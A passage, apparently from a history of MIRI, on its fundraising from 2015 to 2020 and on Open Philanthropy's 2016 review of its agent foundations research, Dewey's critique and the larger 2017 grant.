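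In 2015 MIRI also won money in an open competition run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. FLI had organised the Puerto Rico conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that expert reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million over three years.

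MIRI researchers had a part in four of the grants, according to *July 2015 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015). The largest grant to MIRI itself was $250,000 over three years for its own agenda, enough for three workshops and several years of one researcher's time. Another $49,310 went to AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI supported. Benja Fallenstein and the Cambridge logician Ramana Kumar received $36,750 to study how a proof assistant, a program that helps to write and check mathematical proofs, could reason about itself. Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute received $227,212, with MIRI's Jessica Taylor as collaborator, for algorithms that learn what people want from their behaviour, even when it is irrational.

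MIRI received $166,943 from FLI in 2015, only about a tenth of its contributions that year. But the grants show that MIRI's proposals could pass expert review, at least when the funder had asked specifically for work on AI safety. The Evans grant also paid for work on a question close to machine learning. Taylor was a leading author of MIRI's second research agenda in 2016, which also moved toward machine learning. The grant may have encouraged this shift, though Taylor's own interests could explain both the grant work and the agenda.

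### The shortfall of 2016

In 2016 MIRI tried a single fundraiser, from 16 September to 31 October, instead of the usual two. Its basic target was $750,000, with higher targets of $1 million and $1.25 million. In the appeal, MIRI warned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual. By 19 October it had raised $257,000. A rush of donations in the last week brought the total to $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the basic target.

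After the fundraiser fell short, MIRI said in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) that it had more promising candidates than it could afford to take on for three-month trials. Each extra $75,000 a year would probably have let it try out one more over the next 18 months, up to a limit of three to five. MIRI also said that if donations proved unpredictable, it would have to build larger reserves before hiring.

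During the drive MIRI was in contact with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. In an email that the US Justice Department later released, Yudkowsky (2016) described MIRI's work to him and answered his questions about the fundraiser. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2019 that Epstein had been looking for organisations to donate to and that MIRI had decided against pursuing it. Yudkowsky has since said, partly from what colleagues told him, that MIRI looked into Epstein and turned him down. By both accounts, MIRI received no money from him in 2016. Yudkowsky also said that Epstein gave $50,000 in 2009 to an open-source project that could receive donations under the institute's tax exemption, and that nobody at the institute noticed Epstein's name. Goertzel, in *Goertzel vs Epstein*, recalls about $50,000 from Epstein that year for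 work on a book, and also lists $2,000 donated to the institute for a videographer.

### Did the grant put off small donors?

In the same email, Yudkowsky worried that donors had heard about Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant and decided that MIRI needed less from them. MIRI had tried to prevent this when it announced the grant on 6 September, saying that its growth plans assumed other donors would keep giving as they had the year before (MIRI, 2016).

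MIRI's best guess was that donors were waiting until December, when many people make their yearly gifts. Donors closed the $160,000 gap by 22 December, which partly supports this, but the year as a whole still looks weak. Excluding the grant, MIRI had received $1.23 million by 11 November, so it had about $1.39 million once the gap closed. As far as the dates show, that included $300,000 from one donor, Blake Borgeson. The 2015 total of $1.58 million included a single anonymous gift of $219,000. Without these two gifts, income fell from about $1.37 million in 2015 to $1.09 million in 2016, with nine days of the year left. MIRI had also skipped its winter drive, which could account for much of the difference.

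Grants may not generally deter donors. Open Philanthropy paid MIRI $1.25 million in October 2017, and MIRI reported that its fundraiser soon afterwards raised a record $2.5 million. The comparison isn't clean, though, because cryptocurrency prices had soared and suddenly made some of MIRI's supporters rich.

The grant may also have put people off because Open Philanthropy published serious criticisms of MIRI's research along with it. One reader of the 2016 appeal cited these criticisms at length and thought that a $2 million budget and a request for another million were both hard to justify when outside experts were so unimpressed. The reader bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable, and later conceded the bet.

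Even if the grant caused the whole $160,000 shortfall, MIRI gained $340,000 overall. The grant probably caused much less of the shortfall than that.

### One donor's case for giving

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave to MIRI for the first time in November 2016, despite having doubts about its research. He was a mathematician active in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. He published his reasons for giving, and MIRI pointed other donors to them.

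He had once thought that AI safety most needed to become a normal academic field, and that MIRI's abstract work was less urgent and poorly suited to that goal. By 2016 other people were building the field, and he believed they lacked capable researchers more than money. MIRI had candidates and had just missed its funding target, so a donation was likely to change how much work it did over the next year. He guessed that, for people deciding where to donate rather than where to work, this favoured MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20, though he was very unsure of the number.

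He found neither MIRI's agenda nor any other convincing, so he wanted people to pursue several approaches at once. He thought MIRI's approach deserved more support than before because its share of the field had shrunk as the rest grew. He somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy's criticisms but thought its verdict on MIRI's progress was unfair, because turning a vague problem into a mathematical one is an achievement even if the solution then turns out to be easy.

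His talks with MIRI's researchers over about three years also influenced him. They had often failed to explain their reasons fully, which lowered his confidence that the ideas were right. But he had once thought decision theory nearly irrelevant to AI safety and later saw how it could matter. He took this as evidence that the researchers sometimes understood something important before they could explain it.

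He then listed ways he might be wrong. The money might do more good at a group that trained new researchers, or in research on which causes to support. MIRI might hire people who would otherwise do more important safety work, although he thought its mathematicians mostly lacked the background for that. A shortage of money might also force MIRI to reconsider its direction. He rejected this last argument because MIRI was already changing in ways he liked and because he considered withholding money an uncooperative way to apply pressure. He preferred to give and tell MIRI his concerns, the opposite of what Karnofsky had recommended in 2012.

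Cotton-Barratt's case for giving rests mostly on MIRI's shortage of money, which other donors had partly relieved within weeks. The reasoning held because MIRI said it still couldn't afford as many trials as it wanted, but it would have been much weaker a year later, after the record drive of 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that he had given in the same year as Cotton-Barratt, for strikingly similar reasons.

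Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued that in a field without agreed foundations, outsiders can't reliably judge which work is useful, so researchers do better with secure money and the freedom to follow their own sense of what is promising. She thought that researchers who choose projects that will be easy to explain to donors may avoid the most important ones. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed, but he thought MIRI put too little effort into explaining the work it had already chosen. He expected that explaining it better would also improve the research, since people who try to write an idea down clearly often discover that they don't understand it. Another reader said that donors who knew MIRI only from its website would give to whichever group explained itself best.

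### Matching money in 2018

By 2018 MIRI was much larger. It expected to spend $3.5 million that year, up from $2.1 million in 2017, and had about 1.5 years of reserves. MIRI (2018) now tried to raise enough each year to cover the next year's ordinary spending. It expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, and at most $5.5 million. It had already raised $4.3 million, so the two targets for the winter drive were

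$4.8 million − $4.3 million = $500,000

$5.5 million − $4.3 million = $1.2 million.

The two 2015 drives supplied about 60% of that year's contributions, while the 2018 drive raised $951,817, less than a fifth of that year's total. The 2018 drive also funded a different kind of growth, as MIRI was mainly seeking programmers and engineers and hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace".

About 37% of the money came from matches, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The largest match, $229,000, came from a group of professional poker players through a campaign called the Double Up Drive, and donors' employers added over $62,000. On Giving Tuesday, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match donations to any eligible charity, and the money ran out within 16 seconds. By then, 11 MIRI supporters had made 20 donations worth $40,072. If they had been slower, the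 matching money would clearly have gone to other charities.

The strangest match used a formula by the economist Glen Weyl, Zoë Hitzig and Vitalik Buterin that rewards a charity for having many donors. In its basic form, if people give the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the charity should end up with

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

Under the formula, one person who gives $64 produces $64, but 64 people who give $1 each produce 64² = $4,096. Organisers scale these amounts down when the matching pot is limited. WeTrust, which ran this first trial, used a version of the formula that MIRI's supporters spent a good deal of time trying to work out. They made 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, and MIRI received over 91% of the matching pot. The formula suited a small charity with devoted followers very well, though the whole campaign was worth only about $31,000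 to MIRI.

### Why 2019 was weak

MIRI (2019) told donors that their support had helped it double its research team in two years. It asked for $1 million and received $601,120. MIRI counted just over 259 donors, but it treated all anonymous donors as one person, and there were more of them than usual, so the average gift was below $2,321.

MIRI offered eight possible reasons and said it didn't know how much each mattered:

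- Cryptocurrency, especially Ethereum's, was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors had said they were waiting for better prices.
- MIRI now kept its research private by default. Several donors either disagreed with this or felt they could no longer judge the work.
- US tax changes in 2018 had led some people to alter the size and timing of their gifts.
- MIRI took part in one counterfactual match, down from three in 2018.
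- Its budget had grown so much that some donors may have thought an extra dollar would achieve more elsewhere.
- Chance mattered, because a few large and irregular gifts decide the total. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts exceeded $50,000.
- Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had left them to work directly on the problems they cared about, under the influence of the careers charity 80,000 Hours.
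- MIRI had encouraged people to give early, which may have moved some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018.

Cryptocurrency prices help explain why the 2019 fundraiser raised so much less than the 2017 one, but not much of the drop from 2018, when only about 6% of the money came from cryptocurrency holders. Most of that drop came from the loss of matching money. Excluding matches, the 2018 fundraiser raised about $600,000. The 2019 total included $45,915 from Facebook's match, so donors themselves gave at most $555,000. MIRI published no figure for employers' matches in 2019, but even if they equalled those of 2018, lost matching money accounts for about 70% of the drop.

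Donors' own giving therefore fell much less than the headline figures did. The complaint about secrecy was still serious, because it came directly from several donors and concerned the research itself. Salamon had wanted researchers to be free from having to satisfy funders. MIRI now had more of that freedom, and some small donors responded by withholding donations.

MIRI began 2020 with enough reserves to last 1.2 to 1.4 years and said it could still pursue most of its growth plans. It later noted that it did not hold another fundraiser until 2025.

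## Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant and its doubts

In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced its largest grant so far, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy for the coming year. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning, which included many doubts about the research. In 2012 Karnofsky had objected mainly to MIRI's argument for its work and to how it was run. MIRI had since produced papers, so he and two colleagues could now assess whether the mathematics was good and whether it would make AI safer. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on the risks of AI, focused on the research.

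### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Kumar, on how a proof-checking system can reason about a copy of itself.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, on what counts as a good estimate of something that takes too long to compute.
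- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant and three colleagues, on probabilities for mathematical statements that respect the logical links between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, on learning to predict results that arrive after longer and longer waits.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

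Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, was one of four technical advisers. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI. Two of the four read each paper. Anonymous outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, also read the papers. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential for the time being. Instead, Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

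Beckstead asked the outsiders and the advisers different questions, according to an email of his that Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He wanted the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He told MIRI he was not asking the outsiders about AI risk. He put that question to the advisers, who also had to say how far each paper advanced MIRI's own agenda. A fairly broad group therefore assessed the mathematics, but the assessment of its value for safety came almost entirely from four advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff.

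Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, much of it talking with MIRI's researchers. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. Both groups of reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that all the reviewed work together was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

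The comparison was harsh for an institute that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, but it covered only five results, which were chosen partly to show what newer staff could do.

Opinions were uneven across the nine reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Reviewers were generally unenthusiastic, but the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was the clear exception. It concerns a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to do the same for its successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult because a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't prove in general that whatever its own rules prove is true.

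Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by having the program assume that n extremely large infinite sets exist. Each generation uses up one of these assumptions in order to trust the next, so a program that starts with n of them can approve a chain of n updates. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such layered reasoning to any chosen depth, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

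The two advisers who reviewed this paper disagreed about its value for safety. One thought it about as promising as other safety research, such as the proposals to the Future of Life Institute. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual". They expected AI systems to use logic when it was convenient, not to reason by proving theorems.

*Inductive Coherence* did worse. Its algorithm refines its probabilities round by round and approaches sensible values in the limit. One outsider objected that a person who has to act after a few rounds can't tell how far the current estimate is from the final one. The running time also grows doubly exponentially, roughly like

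2^(2^n),

where n is the number of rounds. At n = 10 this is already about 10³⁰⁸ steps. One of the advisers argued that the paper described eventually perfect reasoning, which isn't the same as safe reasoning. A system that misses a pattern can be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while a system that meets the paper's standard may be certain of something false today as long as it would correct itself later. This adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which fixed a tendency to overestimate in a popular method for training AI by trial and error.

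The two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* disagreed about how difficult its main results were. One thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive them "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write a correct proof. The second reviewer also found several errors in MIRI's proof, though probably fixable ones, and thought it nearly self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about what to do when computing power is short.

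The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to reach. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that it fully understood MIRI's research, and it called its judgment of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought that versions of the agenda could have significant value if pursued well. Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this might be because he understood the problem better. The adviser who had criticised *Inductive Coherence* thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

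### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. At the top of that range it would probably have committed for two years, or $3 million in all, and MIRI could have hired four to six more full-time researchers. That works out at

$1.5 million ÷ 6 = $250,000 to $1.5 million ÷ 4 = $375,000

a year for each researcher, well above a salary, so the sum must have allowed for support staff and reserves as well. The money would have enlarged MIRI's group of six research fellows by between two-thirds and 100%, and brought its yearly budget to about $3.5 million, within the range that Soares wanted. Open Philanthropy decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations.

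Open Philanthropy still decided to make a grant for several reasons, few of which depended on the papers. It thought it might be wrong about the research, which few others would fund. MIRI also seemed to attract people into AI safety without taking them from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI companies. And because MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard safety methods, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI might be especially good at finding ways they could fail.

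The grant was partly a reward for past work. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others took an interest. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this work. MIRI had also given early help to other researchers and to two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Open Philanthropy hadn't foreseen these benefits and thought there might be more like them.

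Open Philanthropy also had practical reasons to make the grant. MIRI shared its values and could use more money immediately. MIRI's research might improve, since most of the researchers were fairly new and some had just begun a second agenda on machine learning. Its senior staff had put several times as much effort into the review as charities usually put into GiveWell's, and Open Philanthropy thought it owed them something for their time.

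But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid of being associated with MIRI. It was also concerned that, apart from Taylor, MIRI's staff had very little practical experience of machine learning.

Open Philanthropy finally settled on half a million dollars a year, the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". This was about what it expected to give good academic groups in the field, though not the very best. It said that MIRI's research alone was not worth that much, but that other benefits made up the difference. A donor who saw only the size of the grant could easily have taken it as praise for the mathematics, although the explanation could have been read as a warning.

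The grant had a strong chance of renewal after a year. After two years, Open Philanthropy expected to do a more thorough review and to continue funding only if it saw a clearer case for agent foundations, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead had asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave the chances below for the outsiders' verdicts, but warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers. The last column shows how the reviews turned out. For *Optimal Predictors*, it also covers the advisers' opinions.

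| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound, not very interesting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Little new, errors in the proof |

Soares was right about the general reception, but he had given only a 10% chance to the one paper that an outsider admired. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When one reviewer did, he conceded that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

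MIRI's prediction included a claim about what the reviews could show. It said that reviewers with limited time probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a bad review is weak evidence. Suppose that a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made progress, and that a reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 95% of the time if it hadn't. After an unimpressed review the odds become

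0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84 to 1,

so the chance of progress falls only from 50% to about 46%. MIRI was entitled to this point, having made it in advance. But if the reviews were such poor evidence against MIRI, an outside donor had equally little evidence in its favour. One sceptical reader of MIRI's fundraising appeal complained that this made it "seem more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

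In a note that Soares published with his own comments, Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect such reviews. He thought that progress at this stage meant seeing clearly which problems were open, and that even a failed proposal helped later researchers see the problem. For example, people who joke that it may be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch haven't yet asked how to design an AI that is indifferent to whether someone uses it. He expected the ideas that eventually worked to be simple enough for a reviewer to think "Oh I could have thought of that", and he thought a difficult proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused. This is plausible about many good ideas, but it left outsiders with hardly any way to tell an important simple idea from an unimportant one.

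Soares was more accommodating and agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to respect logical relationships, so that statements known to exclude each other never have probabilities that add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to learn from patterns, such as those in the digits of pi. MIRI was surprised that the simplest methods for doing these two things didn't work together. Garrabrant and colleagues found logical induction while trying to combine them.

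Soares had thought of the two papers as one result. The other result on his own list was a solution to the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns agents that must learn to predict one another. He gave that paper a better than 40% chance of a good review, a higher chance than he gave any paper in the table, but Open Philanthropy didn't send it out for review because the paper didn't meet its other criteria. He later described the choice of papers as an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn that two of the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's ability, but Open Philanthropy had understood him to mean only that the outsiders' reviews would be weak evidence of it.

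He also denied that MIRI expected advanced AI to be based on logic. MIRI studied logical statements because mathematics already had good tools for them, and because they were the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that can't work out everything its knowledge implies. He regarded an algorithm with a doubly exponential running time as progress, because existing theories of ideal learning couldn't be computed at all.

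Soares thought that two deeper disagreements explained most of the difference. He believed that making a superhuman AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasoned would be much harder than the advisers supposed. He also thought basic research had a better chance than they supposed of changing which kind of AI people built first. If he was wrong on both counts, the advisers' objections to the papers followed fairly naturally, but reviewing the papers could not show whether he was wrong.

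### Dewey's fuller case

Open Philanthropy had promised to say more about the agenda itself. In July 2017, Dewey (2017) gave his own view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, warning that he had very probably made mistakes somewhere. After more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for the research, he found the simplest version the most convincing. In that version, people will at some point build AI systems that they can't correct once the systems are capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they need that account before building such systems.

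Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, mostly in the ways MIRI said, and that some design mistakes would be disastrous. But he doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would prevent those mistakes.

He put the chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in it. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but he didn't know of anyone applying it to a real system. Even if a neural network is in some sense an approximation of an ideal reasoner, describing it that way may not help anyone understand how it fails.

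AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm lowered his estimate further. Social barriers might explain some of it, since MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some had admired the work by Fallenstein and Kumar, which suggested they weren't dismissing MIRI out of prejudice. Researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI proposed, such as how to make an AI accept correction.

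Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers supported it. He attributed their lack of support to social and communication problems, partly because a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously thought well of it. He could not point to a similar group of AI researchers who had studied agent foundations and admired it.

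Given these considerations, he estimated a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He halved this to 10% because he thought other research might make the theory unnecessary. In particular, he favoured training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach based largely on Christiano's writing. Such an AI wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a vague one would be enough for it to know that its user doesn't want to die, and people could correct smaller errors if it checked with them when it was unsure.

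He wouldn't go far below 10%, because he respected MIRI's researchers and they were much more optimistic than he was. He also thought 10% was enough to justify some support, since few other funders would provide it. But the work did less than other safety research to bring AI researchers into the field. MIRI's size seemed about right to him, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### The answers to Dewey

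Soares compared the mistakes he had in mind to a design choice in the C programming language, made in the early 1970s. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. The choice looked minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. Soares expected some early design choices in AI to be very hard to undo, though he didn't expect every bug to be catastrophic. He also thought AIXI was a poor example of what basic theory can do, because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes better examples.

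Wei Dai, whose comparison with cryptography Karnofsky had used in 2012, questioned the drop from 20% to 10%. He guessed that people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much as Christiano's, so Christiano's might look better only because fewer people had looked for its faults. Christiano replied that his ideas were far more concrete, down to code that anyone could criticise, and that many of their problems would turn up in MIRI's approach too. For instance, a logical inductor could be unreliable in much the same way as a machine learning system. Dewey added that he found the arguments for Christiano's approach easier to follow. Both approaches were so far from finished that neither side had much more than impressions on this point.

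Dai's second objection was to the choice of advisers. All four either had a background in machine learning or now favoured methods based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have consulted critics in the same way when it investigated a grant to OpenAI, and two of the four advisers worked at OpenAI. Another reader replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and probably knew it better than anyone outside MIRI. Dai listed other people who knew it well, but the field was small and those who understood the agenda best tended to be already convinced by it. Three of the people he listed had since joined MIRI.

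The weakest part of Dewey's post was how it got from a 10% chance to a budget. One reader suspected that he would have called MIRI's size about right even if it had half or twice as many people, and argued that if a topic had a 10% chance of being essential to human survival, everyone able to work on it should do so. Dewey wanted a modest programme to keep enough work going to find out whether he was wrong, but he never showed that this required six or seven researchers rather than fifteen. Another reader pointed out that Good Ventures had a great deal of money and that good opportunities in AI safety were scarce, so even a doubtful one might deserve more funding.

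*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a summary posted on Less Wrong, quoted an argument much like Cotton-Barratt's for pursuing several approaches at once, since no other group was exploring MIRI's combination of assumptions. This is a good argument for having one such group, but it doesn't show how large the group should be.

### Whether reviewers could have settled it

Expert readers found an error in a proof, identified earlier work that MIRI had missed, and recognised the skill in a paper that MIRI itself had low hopes for. They were less able to judge where a line of research was going. Because they read the papers one at a time, they could easily miss the conflict between *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* that led to logical induction. One adviser did notice it, and said that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two ideas of good reasoning might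 be more interesting than the paper under review.

Open Philanthropy probably underestimated MIRI's progress. When it decided on the 2016 grant, the best evidence was a talk that two people had heard. Within about a year, it changed its mind about further support because of an outside review of the finished paper on logical induction. Waiting to have that paper reviewed would have been a better test than asking more professors about the earlier papers.

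Waiting wouldn't have shown whether the theorem was relevant. A theorem can be deep, correct and surprising without making any AI safer, and whether this one would help depended on what sort of AI people built and when. Open Philanthropy knew its method was limited and asked MIRI for alternatives, but it found none convincing beyond the long conversations it was already having. Soares hoped MIRI's mathematical intuition would become easier to judge as MIRI solved problems or failed to, but that would take years, and a funder had to decide whether to pay for them.

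### The 20-year judgment in 2026

The advisers agreed most strongly about a future in which deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. Ten years later, that future looks close. The most capable systems are based on deep learning, and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential improvement, with AI starting to speed up AI development. Agent foundations has contributed little to how companies build or control these systems. Someone who came up with the main result behind MIRI's work on cooperation between programs made this point in the discussion of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), a history by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. This early contributor called the field "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and saw little connection between it and the AI now under development. The comment is fairly strong evidence because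 the contributor had good reason to claim more for the field.

The advisers were therefore right about how useful the research would be in the future that seems to be arriving. Dewey's alternative has also fared better, at least as a prediction of where AI research was heading. Companies now train their models on human writing and judgments, although that is less ambitious than checking each step of a system's reasoning.

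This doesn't settle the dispute with Soares, who had agreed in 2016 that developers probably wouldn't understand their systems in a principled way. He had hoped that basic research might change this, and it didn't. He had also claimed that making such systems safe would be extremely hard. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that newer models are better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their makers' specifications, but that the improvement isn't enough for the higher stakes. The improvement favours Dewey, but because it falls short, Soares could still be right, particularly about systems much more capable than those tested so far.

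The review also left out a possible harm of the alternatives. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research would work best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that such practical research did much to advance AI's capabilities and helped the three leading companies to push ahead in the name of safety. If he is right, a fair comparison in 2016 would have counted that acceleration against the research the advisers preferred. Agent foundations was too remote from real systems to help them much or to do much harm of this sort.

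In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, Wei Dai disputed that a larger grant would have been harmless, arguing that more money in 2016 would have gone towards MIRI's plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan by then. Dai cited its statements from around 2013, his failure to find a clear retraction, and his memory of Taylor telling him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Ngo answered that MIRI would have had to solve agent foundations first, so the plan "failed gracefully" when it couldn't. Dai may be right about MIRI's long-term ambition, but the larger grant under discussion in 2016 would have paid for four to six more researchers, who would most likely have started by doing more mathematics.

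## Open Philanthropy's grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020

In October 2017, thirteen months after MIRI announced the $500,000 grant, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The new grant paid $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. Open Philanthropy had expected to make the decision later.

The main reason was one very favourable review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said that they were interested in AI safety and that at least one of its close advisers, and the machine learning community generally, considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone so well qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

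Open Philanthropy was also less worried about how a large grant to MIRI would look. It had kept its 2016 grant small partly to avoid the appearance of a strong endorsement. It had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would stand out less.

On balance, the opinions of its technical advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable. But it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different the research was from other work on AI safety. This was enough to settle the sceptical reader's $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman, who asked for the money to go to MIRI.

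### How much one review could show

Open Philanthropy wrote that one such review would not normally lead it to give a lab a comparable grant. Here, the review added to its 2016 case, which had depended little on the papers. Open Philanthropy had also said in 2016 that it could defend any figure up to $1.5 million a year. The new grant was within that range, so the review only had to justify moving from the lower part to the upper part.

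The invented numbers used earlier for an unimpressed reviewer also show what an impressed one is worth. They imply that a reviewer would be impressed 20% of the time if MIRI had made progress and 5% of the time if it hadn't, so a favourable review multiplies the odds of progress by

0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4,

which raises a 50% chance to 80%. If MIRI's work really was hard for outsiders to appreciate, one enthusiastic expert counted for much more than one bored expert.

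A favorable review is weaker evidence if Open Philanthropy asked many people. Suppose it had shown the paper to ten such reviewers and would have acted if any of them liked it. At least one would like it 89% of the time if MIRI had made progress, and 40% of the time if it hadn't. A favorable review would then multiply the odds of progress by only about 2.2, raising the 50% chance to 69%. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many experts had looked at the finished paper. The outsiders who had been unimpressed in 2016 had read other papers, so the new review didn't contradict theirs.

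All of this concerns whether MIRI had made progress in mathematics. The advisers' more serious doubt was whether the mathematics would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy presented the review mainly as an answer to its difficulty in judging technical quality, so it had to rely on the argument about a "nontrivial chance" to address the doubt about safety.

That argument can work even for someone who expects the research to fail. Dewey had put the chance that a mature theory would help significantly at 10%. If success were worth 20 times as much as an ordinary safety grant, and failure nothing, then money for MIRI would be worth

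0.10 × 20 = 2

ordinary grants, although it would be wasted nine times in ten. If the chance were 2%, it would be worth only 0.4 of an ordinary grant, and the money should go elsewhere. The word "nontrivial" could cover either number, and Open Philanthropy gave no figure for how valuable success would be. Still, this is a better argument than the one Karnofsky had rejected in 2012 as Pascal's Mugging, which relied on chances too small for anyone to estimate.

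Open Philanthropy said that the case had become "much more robust", which needn't mean that the chance had gone up. Better evidence for the same 10% chance is a reason to give more if a funder distrusts poorly supported estimates, as Karnofsky clearly did in 2012, but not if the funder simply multiplies chances by values.

One review seems enough to justify the 2017 increase, since the earlier case already allowed a grant of this size. It would be weak support for increasing funding much further, as Open Philanthropy did over the next three years. Its published reasons mention no second review of this kind.

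### Half of the budget

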